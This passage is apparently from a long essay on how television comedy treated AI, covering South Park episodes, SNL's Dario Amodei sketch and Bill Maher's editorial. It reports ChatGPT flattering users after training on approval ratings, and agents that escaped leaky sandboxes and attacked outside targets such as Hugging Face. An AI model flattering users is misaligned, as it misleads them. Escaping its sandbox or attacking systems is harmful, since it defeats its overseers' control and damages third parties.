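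The boys also use ChatGPT for their essays, and Cartman worries that they will lose their advantage if more pupils find out. Their teacher, Mr. Garrison, complains to his partner, Rick, that the essays are now much harder to mark. When Rick tells him about ChatGPT, Garrison realizes he could use it for marking, but not that the children might have used it to write the essays. He thanks Rick for his supportive messages, and later finds out that Rick wrote them with ChatGPT.

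The school then brings in a technician dressed as a falconer, whose falcon, Shadowbane, inspects the pupils' work. Reason's *South Park's Take on ChatGPT* considers the results about as accurate as those of real AI-detection software. The bird correctly finds chatbot writing on Wendy's phone, but Stan sent it, so suspicion falls on Wendy, who never used the app. A detector can at best identify how somebody produced a text, which isn't enough for a school to decide whom to punish.

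Parker exaggerates how completely people would hand over their private lives to a chatbot, but he hardly exaggerates the chatbot itself, which does what people ask. The harm comes from people not admitting that they use it. According to Reason, the jokes rest on a social rule that everybody fudges their work a little and pretends that nobody does, so by that account ChatGPT is no more to blame than a crib sheet.

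### What the writing credit does

Stan gets out of trouble by asking ChatGPT for a story in which he persuades everyone that it was all right to lie about using the app. Events then follow the story. Police arrest Wendy, Stan makes a stilted speech, the officers let her go, and the technician vows to stop the technology companies. Stan decides that a thumbs-up from a human is sometimes better than machine-made lies. When Clyde asks how he managed it, Stan answers, "ChatGPT, dude." The closing credits list Trey Parker and ChatGPT as the writers.

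Stan's speech contains the episode's only political argument, that companies making money from OpenAI's technology shouldn't set the ethical limits of AI. The argument is reasonable, and Oliver had just made a similar one about governments forcing companies to open up their systems. In the story, though, ChatGPT wrote the speech because Stan had been caught lying and asked it for a happy ending. The credit suggests that ChatGPT wrote the speech in real life too, so it may have persuaded viewers who agree with Stan.

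The credit also puts viewers in Wendy's position, because they learn only afterwards that a machine may have written what they heard. Parker at least admits this publicly in the credit, while Stan and Garrison confess only to each other.

Nobody outside the show knows how much of the ending ChatGPT wrote. Reason accepts ChatGPT's writing credit. Cracked's *‘South Park’ Is at the Forefront of the Latest A.I. Controversy* calls the ending a parody of hacky AI-generated storylines, and a human could have written such a parody. Cartman directs an antisemitic insult at Stan that he normally uses on Kyle, who is Jewish. A chatbot might make that mistake, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse to write such insults, so the line looks like Parker imitating a chatbot. If he wrote the whole ending that way, the credit is a small deception in an episode about passing off one author's words as another's.

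Whoever wrote the ending, the joke works only if it is noticeably worse than the rest of the episode. Reason found it formulaic and a little off, but "just coherent enough to do the job". The joke is also about *South Park*, because a machine can imitate the show's formula only if the show has one. Like Jon Stewart's joke about toast, it dates the episode, because it works only while AI is clumsy. If nobody could have told the ending from Parker's own, other writers would have seen the AI's credit as a threat. Hollywood's writers went on strike about eight weeks after the episode aired, partly over AI, and under the agreement that ended the strike, AI cannot be a writer.

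### The oven door

Parker turned to AI's effect on jobs in "Joining the Panderverse", a special that Paramount+ released on 27 October 2023. The main plot is about Cartman and Disney's casting decisions. In the second plot, Stan's father, Randy, can't fix his broken oven door and struggles to find anybody who will. AI now does the work of people with degrees, and handymen are in such demand that they have become absurdly rich.

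This forecast was more accurate than the usual one of robots taking over factories, because chatbots did threaten desk jobs before manual ones. Parker mostly mocks Randy and his fellow graduates, who looked down on practical work and never learned any. The economics are less convincing, because if AI ruins everyone who works in an office, the handymen lose most of the customers who could afford them. The plot also assumes that robots will never be able to repair an oven.

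### "Sickofancy": Randy's very good ideas

At the start of "Sickofancy", broadcast on 20 August 2025, immigration officers have arrested the workers at Randy's marijuana farm, Tegridy Farms, and he tells his family that they may have to sell it. His wife, Sharon, replies that the farm was always his dream, not the family's. Randy suggests that they talk to someone about their marriage, and they consult ChatGPT.

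ChatGPT praises even a plan for salads made of french fries. Sharon points out that it would praise any idea, but Randy ignores her. He and his only remaining employee, a talking towel called Towelie, relaunch the farm as a technology company named Techridy. They take small, frequent doses of ketamine to sharpen their thinking, imitating Silicon Valley executives. Marijuana is still illegal in many states, so Randy also sends Towelie to Washington to persuade President Trump to loosen federal law.

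In Washington, visitors line up to give Trump presents and assure him that he doesn't have a small penis. Towelie discovers that he is Randy's present to Trump. Satan, Trump's lover, whom he treats badly, has also been asking ChatGPT for help. The Associated Press headline *‘South Park’ skewers Trump’s DC police takeover with tanks, Towelie, and Satan* (2025) covers this half of the episode and doesn't mention AI. But both plots are about flattery. Trump's visitors flatter him because they want something, and their flattery keeps him from hearing anything true. Ordinary people like Randy can get the same treatment from ChatGPT.

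When Sharon finds Randy in a ketamine stupor, she tries talking to him in ChatGPT's gushing tone. He confesses that the company has failed and that they must sell the farm to pay their debts. She offers to arrange the sale. Randy realises that he should stop using ChatGPT and hands her his phone, and she swears at it in triumph. Satan and Towelie are still stuck in the White House.

### A real flatterer, four months earlier

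Parker barely needed to exaggerate the praise. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that its responses praised almost anything. One user had described a plan to sell excrement on a stick, a worse business idea than the episode's french-fry salad, and posted the response, which called the plan genius and worth a $30,000 investment. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

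The episode doesn't explain why a chatbot would flatter its users. OpenAI said on 2 May 2025 that it had changed how it rewarded the model during training, in part by adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals restraining flattery. People tend to reward answers that please them, so the human thumbs-up, which Stan had trusted in "Deep Learning", helped produce the flattery at OpenAI. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

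This is a mild case of the alignment problem. OpenAI wanted a helpful model but measured approval, and the resulting model produced answers that won approval at the expense of being helpful. Parker's version shows a gullible man and a silly gadget. Viewers would learn the useful fact that chatbots flatter people, but not that a company had accidentally trained one to do so and released it despite a warning.

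The episode also lets Randy escape too easily. On 7 August 2025, less than two weeks before "Sickofancy" aired, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5. So many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Unlike Randy, who doesn't notice the flattery, many of those customers had noticed the difference in tone and wanted the warmer model.

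Sharon's flattery gets Randy to admit that he was wrong, but a paper published that October suggests that her approach is poor marriage advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In the experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace, and they rated the flattering answers more highly. The findings support Sharon's earlier complaint better than her solution, though she was using flattery to get at the truth.

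Randy loses only a farm that his family never wanted. This small loss keeps the comedy light and makes the chatbot's behaviour easy to recognise, but it understates what flattery can do to somebody who is ill or desperate. When John Oliver covered the same problem eight months later, he included people who had died, which made the stakes clear but left him less room to be funny.

### "Sora Not Sorry": fake videos and a real one

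At the end of September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates realistic video with sound from a written request. Users soon made their own *South Park* clips with it. Cracked collected some in which Cartman takes a self-driving car to a restaurant and argues with Kyle about Tylenol. The characters looked and sounded like the originals, but the clips weren't funny. Cracked wondered whether Parker and Stone would respond on the show.

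They did so on 12 November. Young (2025) recounts the plot scene by scene in *On South Park, Donald Trump and JD Vance Just Want to Know*. A boy called Butters wants revenge on his former girlfriend, Red, so he uses Sora to make a video in which Santa Claus humiliates her. She responds with a video that appears to show Butters being molested by Totoro, the gentle forest spirit from a Japanese film, and it plays at a school assembly. Other children make videos with Popeye, Droopy Dog and other characters. A police detective, Harrison Yates, believes the attacks really happened. When the children won't talk to him, he and his partner go undercover as Rocky and Bullwinkle, the cartoon squirrel and moose.

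Meanwhile, the billionaire Peter Thiel is holding Cartman captive for reasons related to the Antichrist, and keeps Cartman's mother calm by sending her fake videos of him. Cartman objects that the fake Cartman still talks about a snack he hasn't mentioned for five years. It's a good technical joke, because a model trained on old episodes would repeat his old habits. His mother believes the videos anyway, and Thiel tells Cartman that "anyone can make you do anything they want."

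In court, the cartoon dog Bluey testifies against Butters, who admits making the first video but blames Cartman for introducing him to Sora. The police trace the clips sent to Cartman's mother, arrest Thiel and free Cartman. Yates proudly announces they have broken up a huge ring of predators called Sora 2. On Thiel's computer, the police also find genuine footage of Trump in bed with his vice president, JD Vance. Trump says it's all Sora 2. SlashFilm's *South Park Season 28 Has Declared War On AI Deepfakes* recounts that Fox News celebrates.

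Parker spreads the blame widely here. Butters and Red start the trouble, and Thiel exploits it. Visiting representatives of Studio Ghibli, which made the Totoro film, also blame Sora's makers. They shout that hundreds of artists spend three years on what Butters makes in two minutes, and that he can't do whatever he likes with other people's property. Huamani's *'South Park' addresses AI-generated videos and copyright with Totoro, Trump and Bluey* connects this to a real dispute. OpenAI had let people make videos of well-known characters unless the owners opted out. In late October a Japanese anti-piracy organisation demanded that OpenAI stop training on its members' work, and Sam Altman promised rights holders more control. Yates arrests a man and thinks he has caught the software, which is perhaps the best joke about responsibility in any of these episodes.

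Reviewers disagreed about whether the videos are supposed to be convincing. SlashFilm thought one lesson was that such fakes are still easy to see through, and inferred from the jokes in the clips that Parker and Stone hadn't made them with Sora. Huamani drew nearly the opposite lesson, that some people easily fall for fakes and others are easily persuaded that real footage is fake. The plot fits Huamani's reading better, since the police and Cartman's mother are both fooled.

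Trump's excuse, however, works whether or not the fakes are good, as long as the audience knows fakes exist and would rather not believe the footage. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend years before Sora. Parker had a recent example to work from. In September 2025, a reporter asked the real Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, although his press office had already attributed it to maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

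Chesney and Citron argued that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. An episode that teaches viewers to distrust video therefore protects them from Thiel but also makes Trump's excuse a little more plausible. Parker reduces the problem by showing his audience that the footage is real, so the joke is on the people who accept the denial. Oliver had worried that June about losing a shared reality to AI slop, but he blamed the sheer volume of rubbish, while Parker shows someone who benefits from the confusion.

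### The data centres in Butters' backyard

"Billionaire Weenietown" aired on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord and three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Parker and Stone had time to write about extinction, but they wrote about electricity.

*‘South Park’ Revives AI Deepfake Trump* (Ray, 2026) describes disembodied talking penises building data centres behind Butters' house in the town, which has been renamed South America for the season. The power keeps failing while Butters is trying to watch *Dr. Pimple Popper*, so he calls an exterminator, who tells him they are a new strain of billionaire. Boyle (2026), in *‘South Park’ Launches Its Most Degrading and Humiliating Attack on Trump Yet*, compares them to Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Their leader spends the episode telling the others to stop posting on X and appearing on podcasts. Everyone keeps promising that things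 will get better in November. They say they mean the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, but Boyle thinks they also mean the midterm elections.

The game is out by the season finale, "City Endings", on 25 November. Yee (2026), in *'South Park' Lampoons 'GTA VI,' AI and Chinese Spies in Latest Episode*, reports that schools and businesses are empty because everyone is at home playing. Then the power goes out and a mob marches on city hall, where a police officer explains to the mayor how much progress a player can lose mid-mission. According to Unspinly's *‘South Park’ Season Finale Drops Kenny Into ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’*, a comparison of trade-press reports, the mayor made the deal that brought the data centres to town. She blames Chinese cyberattacks instead, and the misled mob turns on the business of a local man, Mr. Kim.

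The most useful character in this story is the mayor, a recognisable type of politician who signs the deal and then points to China. The constant blackouts are an exaggeration, since real data centres have mostly brought complaints about bills and strained grids. The finale aired less than two weeks after the real outages that Stewart had joked about.

In both plots, AI only consumes power. No chatbot flatters anyone and no system escapes. Butters and his neighbours can't choose to stop using it, as Randy did, because they were never asked, so the blame falls on owners and officials. A viewer could finish the season thinking that AI's main danger is an interrupted game. That joke is partly about the townspeople, who get angry only when their consoles switch off.

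### Deep Voodoo

"Billionaire Weenietown" criticises the costs of AI and ends with a deepfake in which a realistic live-action Trump uses the toilet while a real campaign advertisement plays. His penis sings about how much money he has and takes off like a rocket. Boyle doesn't name the studio that made the footage, but Parker and Stone own one that specialises in deepfakes.

Trey Parker and Matt Stone founded the deepfake studio Deep Voodoo in early 2020. Cracked's *'South Park' Sounds Alarm on A.I. Deepfake Tech* reports that the studio has raised more than $20 million and worked on a music video for the rapper Kendrick Lamar. Its first public product was *Sassy Justice*, a web series about a local reporter in Wyoming with Trump's face. In the last episode, he warns viewers that things aren't always what they seem and that "we're all going to have to trust our gut". This is terrible advice,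 because a good deepfake is made to feel real. Detective Yates makes the same mistake in "Sora Not Sorry", where he trusts his gut throughout.

Parker and Stone had been in the fake video business for five years when they made an episode about its dangers. They had reason to dislike Sora 2 in particular, because its users were copying their characters and it offered the public a cheap version of something their company sells to professionals. This makes the speech about artists who take three years over a film sound less disinterested, since Parker and Stone would benefit from a rule that made everyone ask rights holders for permission.

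More uncomfortably, Parker and Stone do to Trump what Butters did to Red, making a humiliating fake of him without his consent. But Trump is the president, the scene is plainly a joke, and nobody will investigate it as a crime, whereas Red is a schoolgirl whose classmates pass the video round. These differences seem enough to defend the Trump scene. However, the objection that the Ghibli men shout at Butters is about property, which would protect Totoro better than Red.

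I think owning Deep Voodoo weakens Parker and Stone's case about copyright but hardly affects the episode's ending. People may dismiss real footage as fake whatever the two of them own, and they probably understood that problem earlier than most comedians because they had been making convincing fakes of Trump since 2020. Cracked suggests that the episode may be a warning about what is to come from Deep Voodoo itself. If so, Parker and Stone are doing on a small scale what AI executives do when they warn about their own products. They might have made a good episode about that, but "Sora Not Sorry" makes Peter Thiel the billionaire with the fake videos instead of them.

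## Making fun of the people who warn: Saturday Night Live's Dario Amodei

*Saturday Night Live* made fun of a figure Parker and Stone had skipped, the AI executive who warns about his own product. On 26 September 2026, Jane Wickline played Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on Weekend Update, the show's parody newscast. Its anchors, Colin Jost and Michael Che, joke about the week's news and interview guests, many of them cast members in character.

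Amodei was an obvious choice that week. Two weeks earlier, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Amodei's company, Amodei had published his essay asking for slower progress. President Trump had also accused him of posing as a perfect little angel. Perkins (2026), in *Saturday Night Live Ends Jalen Brunson's Winning Streak*, called the rest of the episode, the first of the show's 52nd season, listless and thought its host, a basketball star, was hopelessly out of his element. Perkins did like Wickline, who specializes in odd, awkward characters and had just been promoted to the main cast.

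Che asks Amodei to name some advantages of AI, but Amodei can't finish an answer because his two selves quarrel. Business Insider, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* (2026), described one self as media-trained and the other as frighteningly unrestrained. The first tells the second to finish the sentence, and the second replies that he can't. Wickline's Amodei also declares that AI is the devil and that he created it. Strange (2026) reports in *SNL Roasts Anthropic’s Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler* that he begs the public to stop the AI he is building until an inner voice interrupts and tells him to lie. Strange compared the voice to Gollum, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who argues aloud with himself.

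The best line begins like a press release. SNL's Amodei says, "AI is not a weapon. It's a tool," then continues, "A tool for building weapons." He adds, "I urge you to urge me to stop." Pearl (2026) quotes the line with approval in *I Urge You to Urge Others to Watch the 'SNL' Segment*.

Wickline gets the first laugh by letting a reassuring sentence run on too long. She never takes the reassurance back, since a tool for building weapons is still a tool, but repeating "tool" turns the defence into a confession. The second laugh depends on the verb "urge". People who urge usually lack power, like the signatories of open letters, but Amodei runs the company, so he should need urging less than anyone.

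Neither line conveys much of the extinction argument. A tool for building weapons is dangerous because of the people who use it, not because it might escape their control. The devil, like Stewart's gangster mascot, is malicious, but the argument doesn't require AI to be malicious.

The stammering impression also misses that the real Amodei usually has plenty to say in AI's favour and talks quite fluently about both its benefits and its dangers. In 2024 he published a long essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the diseases AI might cure, and 凤凰网 adds that he had spent the weeks before the broadcast promoting Anthropic's results in medical research.

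### The argument in the joke

Without the voices, the case against Amodei goes roughly like this:

1. Amodei says that what his company is building may kill everyone.
2. He keeps building it.
3. Anyone who sincerely believed that, and took it seriously, would stop.
4. So he is either insincere or reckless.

The first premise is fair, though simplified. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, which is vaguer than saying everybody dies. He also worries mainly about more capable successors to today's Claude, but that hardly weakens the criticism, because Anthropic is building those too.

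The second premise is simply true, and his September essay ruled out a halt to training.

The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and the usual reply is that rivals would build the technology anyway. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *p* if Anthropic closes down and *q* if it carries on. Carrying on reduces the danger whenever *q* is smaller than *p*, even if both are high. Someone who believed that *p* was 12 percent and *q* was 10 percent (the figures are invented) could be terrified and keep going to work without being a liar or a fool, so the third premise is false as a general rule.

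*q* may not be smaller than *p*. Anthropic might lower the risk through its safety research, or by accepting outside inspection and making it awkward for competitors to refuse. It might also raise it, because each better Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry. Nobody has a good way to measure either effect, and Amodei runs and partly owns the company whose usefulness he is estimating. His competitors could all give the same reply, and if they do, they all end up building something that each of them would prefer nobody built. Coxon had accused his former colleagues at Anthropic of reasoning in much the same way.

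Amodei's requests for regulation count in his favour here. A company that can't end a race by leaving it can still ask a government to slow everybody down, which is more or less what he did. Wickline's line about urging therefore describes his position quite well, and is unfair only because it leaves out his rivals. The real Amodei wants rules that would bind his competitors too, but in the sketch he sounds as if he wants help restraining only himself.

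Strange reports that sceptics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI are making these requests because they want a government-backed cartel, which would squeeze out smaller companies and the makers of freely available models. Whether regulation would have that effect depends on the rules. An expensive licence for anyone who trains a model would protect the leaders, while a limit on how fast the most advanced models improve would mostly restrain them and let others catch up. Amodei's plan includes such a limit, but it also includes an agreement among the leading companies to compete less hard, as members of a cartel do. His motives would be clearer if he had offered to slow down alone, to his own disadvantage. He did promise to let outside evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, which is a sacrifice, though a much smaller one.

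Nvidia's Jensen Huang voiced this suspicion in 2025, before the essay, when he said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. He also became emotional about the death of his father, whose illness doctors learned to treat much better a few years later, and he gives this as a reason for wanting AI's benefits soon. Pearl doubts that the real Amodei is as conflicted as Wickline's version. Only Amodei can know, but he has reason to be conflicted, because he expects AI to cure diseases and thinks it might kill everyone.

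### A witness and a risk

Even if the argument proved that Amodei was a fraud, the extinction argument would be no weaker, because none of its four premises is about his character.

Most viewers can't judge the premises for themselves and have to rely on testimony, so Amodei's character does matter to them. The head of an AI company who says his own product is dangerous seems credible because he is speaking against his interest, but he is much less credible if the warning actually serves his interest. A viewer who learned that from the sketch could reasonably give Amodei's word less weight. That viewer would be wrong to also discount Geoffrey Hinton, who has no AI company to promote, or the July attack on Hugging Face, which doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

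The first two premises also support a very different conclusion from "so ignore him", which the left-wing magazine Current Affairs put in the title of an article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. The article leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but says that it clearly risks other catastrophes and asks why private companies should have so much power over the future. Wickline's piece fits both this conclusion, which is stricter than anything Amodei proposes, and Trump's conclusion that the whole thing is a hoax, so viewers who found Amodei ridiculous could draw either one.

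### Who laughed, and at what

The first people to write about the sketch disagreed about what it meant. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei portrayed on Saturday Night Live*, an article for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Combs (2026) wrote that the sketch showed worries about AI had entered the mainstream. Strange, in MARS Magazine, also thought AI had gone mainstream, but took the sketch as a sign that the public "is no longer buying the AI doom marketing" of Anthropic and OpenAI.

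Combs's claim is easier to defend. An impersonation works only if enough of the audience recognizes the person, or at least the type, and the show's producers decided that enough would. Two days later, in the Axios article *AI's man of the moment*, Berkowitz (2026) called Amodei the face of AI in America. But viewers can know that he is worried without sharing his worry.

Strange's reading depends on the audience having rejected the warnings. A sketch can't show that, because a few writers chose the jokes and nobody asked the viewers what they believed. The Reuters/Ipsos poll from the week before suggests otherwise, since most respondents worried that AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm. People can distrust the companies and also fear their product, and that distrust is one of the better reasons for the fear.

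The phrase "doom marketing" doesn't fit the sketch well, because the sales talk in it is the reassurance. Amodei's media-trained self wants to say that AI is fine, and his warnings of doom come out when the training fails. In Strange's summary, the evil inner voice tells Amodei to lie while the other self begs for help. The warning is therefore sincere within the fiction, and a viewer who took the sketch literally would think that Amodei is more frightened than he lets on.

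Pearl, at the technology site Gizmodo, found it "soothing" to watch somebody funny make fun of Amodei's routine, and felt it briefly brought "a drop of sanity" to the public conversation about AI. His relief seems to come from hearing someone on television point out how odd the situation is. He doesn't say that the danger now seemed smaller, and people who think it is enormous could feel the same relief.

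Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who has spent years attacking predictions of AI doom, also enjoyed the piece. He responded to a clip of Wickline with a row of laughing emojis, according to 凤凰网. A few days later he told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes his own warnings, whereas accusing him of using doom as marketing does not. Critics could laugh at the same two-minute piece even if they disagreed about which accusation was right.

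LeCun at least had an argument about the technology. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun blamed the summer's rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems. Leaks may well explain how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked targets that nobody had given them, which is what worries people like Coxon. LeCun was also starting his own AI company, AMI Labs, so anyone who judges Amodei by his commercial interests should judge LeCun the same way.

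Amodei himself doesn't seem to have suffered. By Berkowitz's account, Trump's supporters ran a smear campaign against him, then *Saturday Night Live* made him a "punching bag", and then he had a private dinner with Trump at the White House.

### Fear as a sales pitch

The hype criticism was a familiar comic idea long before Wickline's sketch. Just after Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs, possibly within a couple of years, CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) compared him to the head of a soda company. It joked that if such a person announced that soda-making technology was getting so good that it would ruin the global economy, people would think he was lying or out of touch, yet they listen when technology executives talk this way.

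The comparison is funny because soda isn't powerful, but that also limits the comparison, since companies buy AI for its ability to do office work. The same ability alarms employees. This is why a warning about AI can double as a boast, and why an honest person describing it would sound like a salesman.

The comedian Adam Conover, known for the debunking series *Adam Ruins Everything*, made the other half of the criticism, that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. In *A.I. is B.S.*, a video he posted in 2023, he argued that the real risk was what people in the technology industry were already doing to everyone else, not a superintelligent computer taking over. Conover is right that attention is limited, and a politician who spends an afternoon on extinction isn't spending it on biased hiring software. But he treats the two dangers as alternatives when both may be real. Several remedies,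 including outside inspection and legal liability for the companies, would help with both.

In October, Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, made a more careful case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He opened with a powerful new model, alarmed experts and a call for a moratorium, before revealing that he was describing March 2023, when Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for a pause. He quoted Coxon's insistence that the latest warning was "not a marketing stunt" and replied that a warning can be alarmist and also work as advertising. If AI can end civilisation, he wrote, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." Investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Serazio argued that such valuations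 need an extraordinary product, and that nothing sounds more extraordinary than one that could end civilisation.

He doesn't claim that the risk is false. He says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so his argument is hard to refute by showing that the people giving them are sincere. Because his claim is about effects, he would need evidence that frightened people buy more AI or more shares in it.

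Serazio's own research suggests that warnings of extinction don't sell AI to ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The advertisements he mentions offer help with a book club, a child's fan letter and a eulogy. If warnings of extinction attracted customers, companies would presumably use them in commercials. He also calls AI deeply unpopular, which would be surprising if the warnings were effective marketing.

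His theory fits investors better. Anthropic went public on 19 November, six weeks after his article, in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. Its chief executive's warnings of doom plainly hadn't frightened buyers away, but they may not have attracted any either, since the company's sales were growing very fast and would have interested investors anyway.

The hype criticism also does not easily explain the warnings that came before today's AI companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably overtake people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. Stephen Hawking told John Oliver much the same on television in June 2014, eighteen months before OpenAI was founded and about seven years before Anthropic was. None of the three was raising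 money for an AI company. Even the 2023 letter is a weak example for Serazio, because its signatories asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's product and not theirs (though Musk started a competitor within months).

This history shows that the companies didn't invent the worry, though they could still be exploiting it, as a burglar-alarm firm can exploit real burglaries. The founders of both companies started them partly because of this worry, and said they wanted powerful AI to be in careful hands. The people most afraid of the AI race did a great deal to start it, which would give a satirist a better joke than the one about a marketing plan.

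A simpler challenge to people who give these warnings is to ask how AI would actually kill anyone. They answer that a system might design a virus, take over automated weapons or factories, or pay and persuade people to do what it can't do physically. Some add that you can predict a chess grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves. That comparison is reasonable only if the listener already accepts that AI will be far more capable than people in the ways that matter, which sceptics doubt. When a warning doesn't explain how AI would kill people, viewers are left to imagine it from films. Wickline's Amodei doesn't explain it either, and offers only a devil and some unspecified weapons.

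### Robots, grandmothers and chief executives

*Saturday Night Live* made fun of people who sell fear long before it made fun of Amodei. In a fake commercial from 1995, the actor Sam Waterston sells elderly people insurance against attacks by robots, which he says eat old people's medicine for fuel. The insurer invents a danger and sells protection from it. Amodei's position is stranger because his company sells the technology he warns about.

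The show's jokes in 2025 were mostly about what AI products do. That October, Che put a deepfake of Jost into real footage of Trump with Jeffrey Epstein, according to Chortle's *Amy Poehler, Tina Fey and Seth Meyers guest on SNL* (2025). The deepfake did little harm, because Jost was a colleague sitting next to him and the audience knew it was a prank. In a sketch later that autumn, a family uses AI to animate old photographs for a grandmother, with upsetting results. Abdullahi notes in *AI Goes Rogue on SNL, Ruins Grandma's Day* that a real app called 2wai had just started an argument about bringing memories to life. "Rogue" in that headline refers to software that spoils a family picture, but less than a year later people were using the word for agents that broke into other companies' computers.

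In the autumn of 2026 the writers began mocking the men in charge. On 3 October, a week after Wickline's appearance, Che reported that Trump had persuaded AI executives to sign a deal that was "morally binding. You know, like the devil." Christopher (2026) gives the transcript in *SNL Weekend Update Does Vicious Posture Joke About Trump*. The joke identified a real weakness in the White House accord, which was voluntary and had little except the signatories' morals to hold them to it. Two days later, Jon Stewart spent a good part of a monologue on the same complaint.

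Amodei returned as a character on 14 November, in a sketch where the CIA teaches technology executives how to avoid seductive spies. The other executives were Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Peter Thiel and Huang, whose affair with a suspected Chinese agent had prompted it. *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang Walk Into a CIA Briefing* (Strange, 2026) called it the best AI sketch the show had done, although its subject was espionage and sex.

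Huang was the target again on 5 December, when Bowen Yang played him at a Senate hearing opposite Kate McKinnon's Elizabeth Warren. The real Warren had confronted Huang over a $25 million gift towards Trump's White House ballroom and accused him of lying to investors. McKinnon's Warren accused him of betraying "straight people who look like lesbians". *‘SNL’ Legends Reunite to Savage Sex-Mad CEO* (Boyle, 2026) reports that Yang's Huang told the senators he is the only person who can run his company and has "no idea how that company works".

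## Which AI harms comedians chose, and why

The Huang sketch was about an AI company but contained nothing about AI. Late-night comedians often handled the subject this way, taking the week's AI story and focusing on the person in it. Bill Maher, Jimmy Kimmel, Jimmy Fallon, Stephen Colbert, Seth Meyers and Greg Gutfeld tell topical jokes outside the four main programmes. Of these hosts, Maher seems to have been the only one who argued on air before September 2026 that AI might kill everyone.

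### Bill Maher, five months early

Maher has hosted *Real Time*, a weekly HBO show of interviews and political argument, since 2003. He ends the show with "New Rules", a scripted editorial with jokes. On 17 April 2026 he devoted the editorial to AI and said that if the people in charge of it were scared, it was time to "shut the whole thing down" until somebody understood what was going on.

According to LateNighter (2026), a news site about late-night television, Maher was responding to Anthropic's announcement that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic planned to let about 40 big companies use it to find and fix such flaws, and Maher sarcastically called these companies "the good guys". He also correctly pointed out that a system trained to fix software flaws probably knows how to exploit them,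 and three months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Maher asked whether the plan was to create a superintelligence that can outthink us and then just see what happens, "Like getting the cat high?" The joke sums up the first two premises of the extinction argument fairly well, that companies are trying to build a superintelligence and that they don't know how to control its goals. The comparison understates the danger, though, because a high cat can do little harm.

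Maher was better on probability. TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders* quotes him putting the chance of extinction at 20 percent and asking whether those weren't about the odds of Donald Trump beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. He was roughly right, since FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Trump a 29 percent chance and *The New York Times* gave him 15. The comparison reminds viewers who find 20 percent reassuring that something about that unlikely has happened. But it hides a difference in the quality of the estimates, because the election forecasters had polls and past elections to work from.

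Maher also tried to explain how AI might be dangerous, which few comedians did. He called AI programs geniuses and psychopaths, and said that in war games they choose nuclear weapons far more often than people do because they have no conscience. That is a reason to keep generals from using them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would escape human control, since a program that launches missiles in a simulated war is playing the game it was given.

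Maher's choice of culprits was odd, since he called them sociopaths but needed his audience to believe several of them. He showed pictures of the people who run AI and said they were "five guys" who couldn't read a social cue between them. By LateNighter's list, one of the five was Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and runs no AI company. Maher then used Hinton's warnings as evidence. He also praised Elon Musk as the smartest of them on AI's dangers, although Musk owns one of the competing AI companies.

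After the broadcast, Maher wrote on X that he had considered doing the piece without jokes, for the first time in 23 years, to show how different he felt this issue was from any other. He kept the jokes, including one about American Airlines' wifi. On his podcast, just after mentioning Trump and nuclear weapons, he told the actress Lisa Kudrow that he was more scared of AI than of anything, according to TheWrap's *Bill Maher Explains His Fears Surrounding AI*.

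Maher had already discussed AI with several guests. Musk appeared in April 2023, and InsideHook's *Elon Musk Visited “Real Time” To Talk AI and Social Media* gives AI as one of the two main subjects. In 2024 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist about merging people with machines, promised Maher a richer imagination. InsideHook reports that Maher replied, "I don't even know if I want to live in this brave new world." Tristan Harris, whom Jon Stewart had interviewed the previous autumn, came on in 2026 to discuss the search for common ground between optimists and pessimists, according to InsideHook's *Bill Maher Discussed AI and the “Anti-Human Future”*.

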